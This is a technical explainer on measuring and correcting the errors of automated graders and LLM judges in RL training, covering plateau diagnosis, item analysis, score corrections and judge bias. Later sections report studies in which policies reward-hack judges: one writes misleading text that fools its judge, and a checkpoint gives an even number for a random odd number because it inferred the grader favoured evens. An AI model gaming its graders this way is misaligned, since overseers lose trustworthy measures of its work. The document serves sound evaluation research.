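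When a second grader rescores the checkpoints, the change in score between them matters more than the level, because the second grader may be stricter or more lenient than the first. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges that grade computer-using agents, found that judges were better at ranking the quality of attempts than at assigning the right rating. The best judge was about 90% accurate on whether an attempt succeeded but only a little over 60% accurate on finer ratings. The second grader still has to be reasonably accurate, since its errors can make the change between checkpoints look smaller than it is.

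If both curves are flat, the model has probably stopped improving, but the grader may still have caused the stall. The earlier checks, unlike regrading, can reveal whether it did.

In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising until near the end of training, while the scores from their panel of frontier judges rose much less and then levelled off.

Because such a panel is expensive, they also developed a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

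$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write if shown it. Within each of four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of the scores' peak. The gap is a promising warning sign, but four runs is a small sample, and the measure is only useful if the rubric is sound.

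Regrading can also introduce errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which lets users regrade saved transcripts with newer code. An announced update to its banking tasks turned no pass into a failure, but it reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise rankings among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the telecom tasks, the software identified one mode of operation by a particular agent's name, so it graded four files from a closely related agent in the wrong mode and gave no error message. It is sensible to regrade some transcripts with the original grader first and check that the scores match the old ones.

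### One run, several verdicts

Changing how a test obtains and reads the answers can also change the result. A small experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using a different reward in each run. One run rewarded the model only for putting its answer inside the requested tags. Use of the format rose from 44% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%.

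Another run rewarded the model if the last number in its response was correct. The model's accuracy on randomly sampled responses, scored by the same rule, rose from 26.5% to 32.5%. But on a separate test, the trained model scored 32% and the untrained model scored 46%. That test used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify the final answer. Decoding probably accounts for most of the difference between the two measures, because the untrained model scored about 44% with greedy decoding and the last-number rule.

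A third run, which rewarded only correct answers inside the tags, raised accuracy by that measure from 10% to 27%. Accuracy by the last-number rule was 28.2%, barely above the untrained model's 26.5%. Most of the apparent gain came from the model using the tags more often.

Each reward had only one training run, and the greedy test had 50 questions, so the fall from 46% to 32% is a difference of seven questions and could be chance. The collapse under the format reward is much more convincing because it was large and lasted through every later checkpoint. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses a similar design for mathematics and code, with one fixed reward per run and several ways of scoring the result. When comparing checkpoints, a team should keep the decoding method, length limit and answer extraction the same, then change one at a time to see whether the plateau depends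 on it.

### Questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass

Item analysis, a statistical method, can use results from many models to find suspicious questions without anyone reading them. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound question. Suppose five models have overall scores of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, and only the two weakest pass a certain question. The correlation between passing that question and the overall score is −0.87, which suggests that the reference answer or the grader may be wrong.

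Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) give this idea a formal basis in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. If a model's total score captures everything the benchmark reveals about its ability, success on any two questions should never be negatively correlated. For each question, they calculate the average tetrachoric correlation with all the others. This statistic treats each pass or fail as the visible result of an underlying continuous quantity and estimates how closely two such quantities are related. They send the questions with the lowest averages to an expert.

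Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each, and had experts review the 50 most suspicious questions per benchmark. On the benchmark where the method performed best, 84% of those questions had real flaws. Some of the flaws were grading faults. One GSM8K question gave its prices in the form $0.25, but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so it penalised models for copying the question's notation. Flawed questions can badly distort a ranking when most models score near the top. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K, after which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

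Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fit a curve to each question:

$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

$P$ is the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ gives the reference answer, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The floor $c$ is the probability for a very weak model, and the ceiling $d$ is the probability for a very strong one. The curve is fitted twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once with $d$ fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models give the reference answer less often than weaker ones, so the reference answer is suspect.

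In a test with 114 models and about 21,000 questions, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong reference answers, excluding those with no clear answer. GPT-5.4 judged most of the reference answers, so the figure partly reflects agreement among strong models. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference, reached 91.5%.

Item analysis suits public benchmarks better than a single training run, because it relies on a varied group of models and checkpoints from one run are too alike to replace one. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, and *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning that estimates for individual questions are poor with only 30 models. In Land and Bikel's tests, the accuracy of the top 100 flags fell from 98% with all 114 models to 71% with seven.

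The method also cannot flag a question that every model fails, because it does not separate strong models from weak ones. It may wrongly flag a question that tests an unusual skill, or one on which strong models make the same tempting mistake, so a flag is a reason to have an expert read the question rather than to delete it.

### An invented case: flat at 12%

In this invented example, a team trains a model to turn doctors' notes into instructions for patients leaving hospital. A judge checks each answer against eight criteria, and the reward is the share of them that the answer meets. The team also tracks the percentage of answers to 200 test notes that meet all eight criteria. It reaches 12% at step 200 and is still 12% at step 600.

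1. **Known outputs.** Doctors have written instructions for 50 of the notes, and the judge passes only six of them. It rejects every empty answer and every answer meant for another patient. The grading is too harsh, with no sign of obvious false acceptances.
2. **Transcripts.** A doctor reads 40 of the 176 failures from step 600 and considers 22 of them good. The judge's only objection to those 22 is that they tell the patient to return "in two weeks" without giving a date. The doctor also reads all 24 passes and finds no mistakes.
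3. **Unsolved tasks.** In 64 attempts per note, 24 notes pass almost every time and 176 never pass. The 24 are short, routine cases, and they are the only notes that include the discharge date, which the model needs to work out a calendar date.
4. **Plots.** The follow-up criterion has a pass rate of 12% at both checkpoints, while the average for the other seven rises from 84% to 93%. Only 15% of training groups have zero variance, so the policy can still learn.
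5. **Rewrites.** When the team replaces "in two weeks" with the correct date in the 22 good answers, all 22 pass. Changes to the layout make no difference.
6. **Regrading.** A second judge with the same rubric gives pass rates of 12% and 13%, which seems to confirm the plateau. But the criterion reads "states the date of the follow-up visit", so both judges are applying it correctly. The team rewords it to accept an interval, and the second judge then gives 34% at step 200 and 60% at step 600. The original judge's new scores are within two points of these.

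A misspecified criterion made the model appear to plateau, keeping the curve flat while the model improved by 26 points. The team should correct the rubric and regrade the old outputs before changing the training method.

If the reward had required all eight criteria, the same mistake would have stalled training, and the regraded curve would have been flat too.

### Matching patterns to causes

If the grader passes these checks, the remaining explanations are the tasks, the training method and the model. Comparing pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, can help narrow these down. If a model rarely succeeds on its first attempt but often succeeds within 100, it can produce good answers that training is failing to reinforce. That suggests a problem with the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the model) or with exploration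 (how widely the model tries different answers).

A true limit is the hardest cause to establish, because the evidence for it is that every fix has failed. Larger groups, easier starting tasks or partial credit may restart progress, so a team should try at least some of these before concluding that the model can't improve further.

| Likely cause | Good outputs and sampled failures | Scores and groups | Regrading, or a further test |
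|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh grader | Grader rejects good work | Many all-fail groups, or one criterion stuck near zero | A better grader gives higher scores, which rise unless training has stalled |
| Misspecified rubric | Careful people applying the rubric agree with the grader, but experts dislike the result | One criterion stuck, or a high reward for poor answers | The curve changes only when the rubric does |
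| Exhausted task set | Few failures, many of them on broken tasks | Mostly all-pass groups | Scores still differ between models on harder tasks |
| Optimiser or exploration problem | Failures are fair | Many correct all-fail groups, or varied rewards with little change in the policy | Flat under a better grader, but new training settings restart progress |
| True limit of the model | Failures are fair | Success stays rare even in many attempts | Flat under several graders and training settings, while a stronger model improves |

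## How is a grader's accuracy measured, and how are its scores corrected?

A team can estimate how often its grader makes mistakes and correct the reported score for them. Both steps require people to label a sample of outputs as good or bad. If the grader is weak, the corrected score can be less precise than a plain average of those human labels.

### Estimating the two error rates

People should label a random sample of outputs as good or bad, ideally without seeing the grader's verdicts. Suppose the sample contains 100 good outputs, of which the grader rejected 40, and 100 bad ones, of which it accepted five. Its estimated false rejection rate is then 40%, and its estimated false acceptance rate is 5%.

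Each error rate is estimated from only one kind of output, good or bad, so its precision depends on how many outputs of that kind people have labeled. With 100 good outputs, an estimated false rejection rate of 40% has a 95% interval of about ± 10 points. With ten, the interval is about ± 30 points. Measuring this rate on a weak model therefore takes many labels. If only 5% of the model's outputs are good, people have to label about 2,000 to find 100 good ones.

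The labels used to measure a grader's accuracy can be wrong or disputed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that five experts can share an interpretation that another qualified group would reject. In that case, the grader's error rates measure how often it disagrees with those five experts.

### Why agreement can mislead

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of outputs on which the grader and human raters agree. This share is not very informative when most outputs fail. If the raters judge 5 of 100 outputs good, a grader that rejects everything agrees with them 95% of the time, although it cannot tell good outputs from bad.

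Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the grader gave the same number of passes at random. For the grader that rejects everything, both are 95%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Peng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.808 and a raw agreement of 90.4% between the two groups of people who labelled RuVerBench.

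Kappa changes with the share of good outputs even when the grader stays the same. A grader with false rejection and false acceptance rates of 10% has a kappa of 0.80 if half the outputs are good, but only 0.43 if 5% are good. Comparing kappas from an easy test and a hard one can therefore be misleading.

Kappa also doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. Suppose half the outputs are good. A grader that rejects 40% of good outputs and accepts no bad ones has a kappa of 0.6, and so does one that accepts 40% of bad outputs and rejects no good ones. The second grader is usually more dangerous when used as a reward, because the policy may learn to produce the bad outputs it accepts.

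*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for judging graders by balanced accuracy, which RuVerBench and RubricEval use. It equals (1 + J)/2, where J is 1 minus the sum of the grader's two error rates (the share of good outputs it rejects and the share of bad outputs it accepts). Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the share of outputs that are good. But it doesn't show which error rate is higher, so a team still needs to report both.

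These figures do not show whether the errors fall on the cases that matter. A judge may agree with experts on routine passes but overlook most subtle defects, which may be what the team wanted it to find. Measuring agreement between judges can also fail to reveal weaknesses that an attacker would exploit. Roy and colleagues had a model write responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and 46.4% of these attempts succeeded. Rewriting the criteria lowered the rate to 36.0%, but a standard measure of agreement between three judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519.

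### Correcting the reported score

The formula for the reported rate turns a true success rate into the score that a faulty grader would give. Solving it for the true rate *t* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$t = \frac{\text{reported rate} - a}{1 - a - r}$$

If a grader passes 30% of outputs, with a false acceptance rate (*a*) of 5% and a false rejection rate (*r*) of 40%, the true pass rate is (0.30 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.40), or about 45%.

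The uncertainty in the error rates carries over to the result. If the false rejection rate were 30%, the corrected score would be 38%, and if it were 50%, the corrected score would be 56%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* combines all the sources of sampling error in one formula:

$$\text{variance of } t = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-t)^2\,a(1-a)}{m_{\text{bad}}} + \frac{t^2\,r(1-r)}{m_{\text{good}}}\right]$$

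Here *p* is the reported rate, *n* is the number of outputs that only the grader scored, and the two *m*'s are the numbers of bad and good outputs that people labelled. Because the formula divides by J², halving J doubles the width of the interval if nothing else changes.

With 1,000 graded outputs and 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected score in the example is 45% ± 10 points. The correction removed the grader's bias, but the team could have had a smaller margin, ± 7 points, by ignoring the grader and averaging 200 human labels from a random sample.

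The paper calculates that if the true rate is 50% and the two error rates are equal, the correction beats human labels alone only when both error rates are below about 15%, even with an unlimited number of graded outputs. None of the seven judges it tested was accurate enough for this on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, but even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

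### Which outputs to label

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the labelled outputs as on the ones being scored. This assumption can fail when the labels come from an early checkpoint, because the policy's outputs change during training. If the team in the example had kept using a false rejection rate of 20% measured at the start of training, it would have corrected the score to 33% instead of 45%.

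Using one model's labels to correct another model's score carries the same risk. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a severe case on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
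|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both scores with the same error rates made the wrong answer look more certain. Using a separate set of error rates for each score removed that false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++, which the next part explains, did get the direction right, but its interval missed the true value.

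The paper recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing labels, but this check can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a method that can allow for different error rates in different groups of outputs.

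A sample also has to include both accepted and rejected outputs. Suppose the grader accepts 300 of 1,000 outputs, and people label 100 of the acceptances and 100 of the rejections. They find that 91 of the accepted outputs and 26 of the rejected ones are good. Scaled up to all 1,000 outputs, that makes 273 good acceptances and 182 good rejections, so the false rejection rate is 182/455, or 40%. Without scaling, the rate would be 26/117, or 22%, which is too low because the sample contains a third of the acceptances but only a seventh of the rejections. A team that labelled only rejections would learn that about a quarter of them were wrong, but could not calculate either error rate.

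### Combining a few human labels with many judge scores

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares it with the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the improved version, PPI++, the estimate is

$$t = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{unlabelled}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

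$\bar{y}$ is the share of labelled outputs that people passed, and the two *p*'s are the shares of unlabelled and labelled outputs that the judge passed. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

For example, people might pass 46% of 200 outputs. The judge passes 32% of the same 200 and 30% of another 1,000 that nobody has labelled. The labelled sample therefore seems slightly better than the rest, so the estimate should be a little below 46%. The original form of PPI uses a λ of 1, which gives 44%. PPI++ uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. For this grader that is about 0.54, which gives 45%.

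The margin of error is about ± 6 points, compared with ± 7 for the human labels alone and ± 10 for Rogan–Gladen. When the judge is poor, the best λ is close to zero, so PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels and doesn't magnify the judge's errors. The next table applies the paper's variance formulas to a model with a true success rate of 50%, using 200 human labels and unlimited judge scores. Human labels alone would give a margin of ± 6.9 points.

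| False acceptance and false rejection rates | J | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% each | 0.9 | ± 3.4 points | ± 3.0 points |
| 10% each | 0.8 | ± 5.2 | ± 4.2 |
| 20% each | 0.6 | ± 9.2 | ± 5.5 |
| 30% each | 0.4 | ± 15.9 | ± 6.4 |
| 40% each | 0.2 | ± 33.9 | ± 6.8 |

PPI++ instead assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being scored. A labelled set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, which suits Rogan–Gladen well, would bias PPI++ towards 50%. Rogan–Gladen remains valid when the labelled set has a different share of good outputs from the set being scored, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. For a policy in training, it is usually easier to justify treating a fresh sample as random than to justify assuming constant error rates, which favors PPI++.

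With real judges, the benefit can be tiny. *Efficient Inference* tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. But the standard formula gives intervals only about 24 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so these judges seem to have added nothing. The strongest reason to correct the scores was that, in several comparisons, intervals computed from the raw scores never contained the true win rate.

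*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares LLM judges' scores with workers' ratings, also found no consistent gain. The judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the workers' ratings, so even an ideal linear correction could have reduced the estimate's standard deviation by only 4.3%. Calibration brought the judges' average score very close to the workers' average, but a constant that didn't depend on the judge's scores matched the overall share of acceptable outputs about equally well. A matching average therefore doesn't show that a judge can tell good work from bad.

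Whichever method a team uses, readers need to know whether a score is raw or corrected, how many human labels there were and where they came from, and both error rates with their intervals. *Bias and Uncertainty* adds that when J is low, a team should make a weaker claim rather than look for the estimator that gives the most favorable result.

### Modelling the grader and the models together

These corrections treat each output as good or bad. For ratings such as 1 to 10, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a regression that estimates the grader's bias and the models' quality at the same time. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. A simple version for two models and two graders is

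$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 G M$$

*G* is +1 if an automated grader gave the rating and −1 if a person did, and *M* is +1 for one model's answers and −1 for the other's. The result, φ, is a position on a continuous scale, and estimated cut-off points divide that scale into the ratings 1 to 10. A negative β₁ means the automated grader is stricter than the person, and β₂ measures the difference between the models. If β₃ is not zero, the grader favors one model more than the person does, as might happen if the same company made both the grader and that model.

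The researchers fit the regression with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each effect. A team can add answer length, the question and more graders to the regression, and can calculate how uncertain its agreement figures are. It can also decide in advance what difference is too small to matter. The approach helps separate random disagreement from consistent bias, which a single kappa cannot do.

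The regression can find only the biases that someone thought to include, and it still needs human ratings as a reference. The paper's worked examples show how to carry out the analysis, but they use simulated data, so they don't show how well it works on real graders.

### The most that a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

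To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and 90% of the judge's verdicts are right. In the best case for the correction, all of the judge's errors are false rejections. Out of 100 answers, the judge then accepts 80, all of them good, and rejects 20, of which ten are good and ten are bad. Because a rejected answer is as likely to be good as bad, even unlimited judge scores only make 100 human labels as informative as about 180 would be alone, a 44% saving in human labels. If the judge and the model remain equally accurate, the greatest possible saving approaches half as their accuracy approaches 100%.

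Dorner and colleagues achieved even smaller savings in their experiments. The limit matters most for the newest models, since there may be no stronger model to judge them. It does not apply when something such as a reliable reference answer makes the judge's verdicts more accurate than the model's answers.

### What a panel of judges adds

If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far this holds for nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people.

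To measure how much the votes overlap, Kohli calculated the effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6.

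The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates inferred from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the independent one.

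Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem of correlated errors. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and pairs from the same company were only slightly more alike than other pairs. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more similar.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity cannot explain most of the overlap, because the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The tests covered short classification tasks and pairwise choices, so the figure might differ for judges that apply a long rubric.

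A panel can still be useful when a team has no human labels to identify the best judge, since the team might otherwise pick an average one. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main dataset, 4.5 points below the panel. Disagreement among the judges is also a useful warning. The panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine agreed, but on only 63.1% of the others. A team can send the disputed outputs to people first, but it should still check some unanimous verdicts, since about one in eleven was wrong.

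### Correcting rewards during training

The same arithmetic can correct rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this a backward correction. In its simplest form, it replaces each pass-or-fail reward with

$$\text{corrected reward} = \frac{\text{reward} - a}{1 - a - r}$$

With a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 40%, an accepted rollout gets a corrected score of about 1.73 and a rejected one about −0.09. Good rollouts then average 1 and bad ones 0, as they would with a perfect grader. But each wrongly rejected rollout still gets −0.09, because the formula does not identify which verdicts were wrong.

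In GRPO, this formula alone has no effect, because the advantages stay the same when all rewards are shifted and rescaled in the same way. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore also corrects for the effect of errors on the standard deviation. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the paper shows that errors shrink the average update by a factor of J and that correcting the rewards restores its size. This matters mainly when training also penalizes the policy for drifting from its reference copy.

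The method raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in programming. Those experiments left out the usual limit on the size of each policy change. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring this limit in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about six points, so ordinary training might gain much less from the correction.

Cai and colleagues also tested a forward correction, which adjusts the policy update instead of the reward. They found that both corrections did better than uncorrected training across several models and datasets. With the forward correction, the policy learned faster and training stayed stable when the grader made more errors. To keep the estimated false rejection rate up to date, they had a small language model recheck answers that the rule-based checker had rejected.

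All of these corrections assume the error rates are the same for every question. Suppose a checker is perfect on half the questions and rejects every answer to the other half. Its overall false rejection rate is 50%, so the backward correction doubles the reward for every accepted answer. This doesn't help on the questions where the checker rejects everything, because all the rollouts still score the same, and the other questions needed no correction.

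When the reference answer is wrong, an overall correction strengthens an update that already points in the wrong direction. This may be why the correction Zhu and Kang tried did not help. Such errors call for repairing the reference answer or rechecking individual verdicts, as TinyV does.

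## Why audit the grader separately from the model it grades?

A grader's scores don't reveal its own error rates, so measuring those takes other evidence. Four arguments support doing this separately from evaluating the model: a score mixes the model's performance with the grader's errors, graders share errors with the models they grade, a grader's accuracy changes as the model improves, and training steers the model toward the grader's mistakes. Each argument is sound but applies to fewer cases than it may seem to.

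### One score, three unknowns

The reported score depends on the model's true success rate, the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate. If all three can change, a series of scores cannot show which of them did. In each of these invented cases, the reported score is 40% at the start and at the end:

| | True success rate | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
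| Model unchanged | 40% → 40% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Model improved | 50% → 80% | 20% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Model got worse | 40% → 20% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 25% |

Outside evidence, such as a set of outputs that experts know to be good, helps by fixing one of the unknowns.

This argument applies only to the scores, because the outputs contain more information. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with judges that gave a bonus for one planted feature, such as a particular format. An AI agent then searched the training logs of prompts, outputs and scores for the step at which the policy began to exploit the bonus. Gupta and Joshi report that the agent, which had no access to the judge, flagged all six runs in which this happened. A real judge would be harder to audit this way because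 it has several biases at once.

### Judges that favor their relatives

A judge may be too lenient towards its own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models write answers and judge one another's. For programming tasks, each criterion was a hidden test, and the judge had to say whether the code would pass it. Running the test gave the correct verdict, so that verdict didn't depend on anyone's taste.

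A judge's self-preference can be measured by dividing its false acceptance rate on its own failures by its average rate on the failures of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, which was 97% accurate overall, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B.

GPT-5's ratio may be high partly because its mistakes are harder to spot than those of weaker models. When the researchers compared only code that was similarly hard to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands and zero in the easiest. The ratio probably also makes the problem look worse than it is, because such an accurate judge rarely passes other models' failures. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically clear preference for their own outputs.

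Self-preference can still change a ranking. On HealthBench, with scores adjusted for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points higher than the majority vote of five judges did, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. The two Llama 4 judges showed no strong preference for their own or each other's answers. On the instruction-following test, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

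The bias can also extend to models trained on the judge's outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to the same 30,000 prompts from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set. The three large models then judged the students against one another. The paper's leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gave its own student a 62% win rate and the other judge gave that student 38%, the average would be 50% and the score would be 12/50, or 24%.

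The next table shows how the score for Mistral-7B students changed with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One model trained on the other's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

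The effect is not universal. The score was close to zero when the two judges were GPT-4o and Llama, even though each was judging its own student. It was also much lower, at 5.2%, when the students learned from the large models' preferences between answers instead of copying the large models' answers.

The judges seem to show this bias without being able to identify their own students' answers. When asked to do so, they did no better than guessing, whereas a small text classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style roughly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini, so the judges probably respond to familiar style. Changing the judge's prompt did not help. Calibrating the judge on separate data helped most, reducing a related measure of bias, based on human labels, from 17.8 to 7.3.

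These biases affect reporting more directly than training. GRPO cancels any bonus that a judge gives to every rollout for a prompt, so self-preference affects learning only if the judge prefers the rollouts in a group that are most like its own writing. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking and cause earlier plateaus, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Accuracy that goes out of date

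A judge that performs well at the start of training may do worse later because the policy's mistakes have changed. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B correctly rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models are more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

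If the judge accepted 95% of correct answers in both cases, its J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. If a policy's mistakes became as hard to spot as Qwen3-32B's while its true success rate stayed at 40%, its reported score would rise from 57% to 88%.

Drift can also hide progress. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges in this study rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, so a policy that learned to solve such problems would have about half of its new correct answers rejected. Zhou and colleagues trace many of these rejections to the judge's own attempts to solve the problem. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections followed a mistake in the judge's solution.

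This comparison is between different models, not between stages of one model's training. A judge with a reliable reference answer should also drift less. Gupta and Joshi treat drift in graders that have a reference answer as a hypothesis, but they cite direct evidence of drift in a policy that grades itself by treating its most common answer as correct. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

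### Training finds the grader's mistakes

Training reinforces the outputs that the grader scores highest, which include both the best ones and those it overrates. The grader's error rate on what the policy is currently learning can therefore be much higher than its average error rate. Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel of frontier judges used by Mahmoud and colleagues on 17% of medical criteria. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met during training, the share that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. That policy had seven billion parameters, and the rise was similar for policies with 14 and 32 billion.

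A grader can also pass a fixed test and still fail in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small verifier, fine-tuned for mathematics, that did well on such a test. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled answers to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o regrade them. The two graders agreed closely until about step 450, when the verifier's rewards rose well above GPT-4o's. The policy's accuracy then fell, and training eventually collapsed. Training with a rule-based checker remained stable.

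Regrading with a stronger judge does not always reveal the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a trusted reference judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its ratings from 0 to 9, and then used those judges to train policies. When the smaller judges rated responses without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum reward while the reference judge's ratings fell. When the smaller judges reasoned first, the reference judge's ratings rose too, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster.

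One policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, consistently avoided the task and wrote text that misled the judge. The researchers found this by reading its outputs. From the scores alone, the reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem. Changing the reference judge's instructions to target the policy's behavior did not stop it. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers with those of another model, which was higher than DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Policies based on two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard.

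The small judges' agreement with the reference judge did not predict which policies would fool it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9 and trained the policy that fooled both large judges. Another, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0, but its policies scored well only with the judge that trained them. Of the two, only the smaller had been trained on the reference judge's written reasoning. It may have inherited some of the reference judge's weaknesses, and if so, the reference judge was not an independent check on it. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are also both OpenAI models.

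### A model that sides with the grader

Training on rewards may also teach a model to infer what its grader rewards and act on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a late training checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. The model answered 4 when stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

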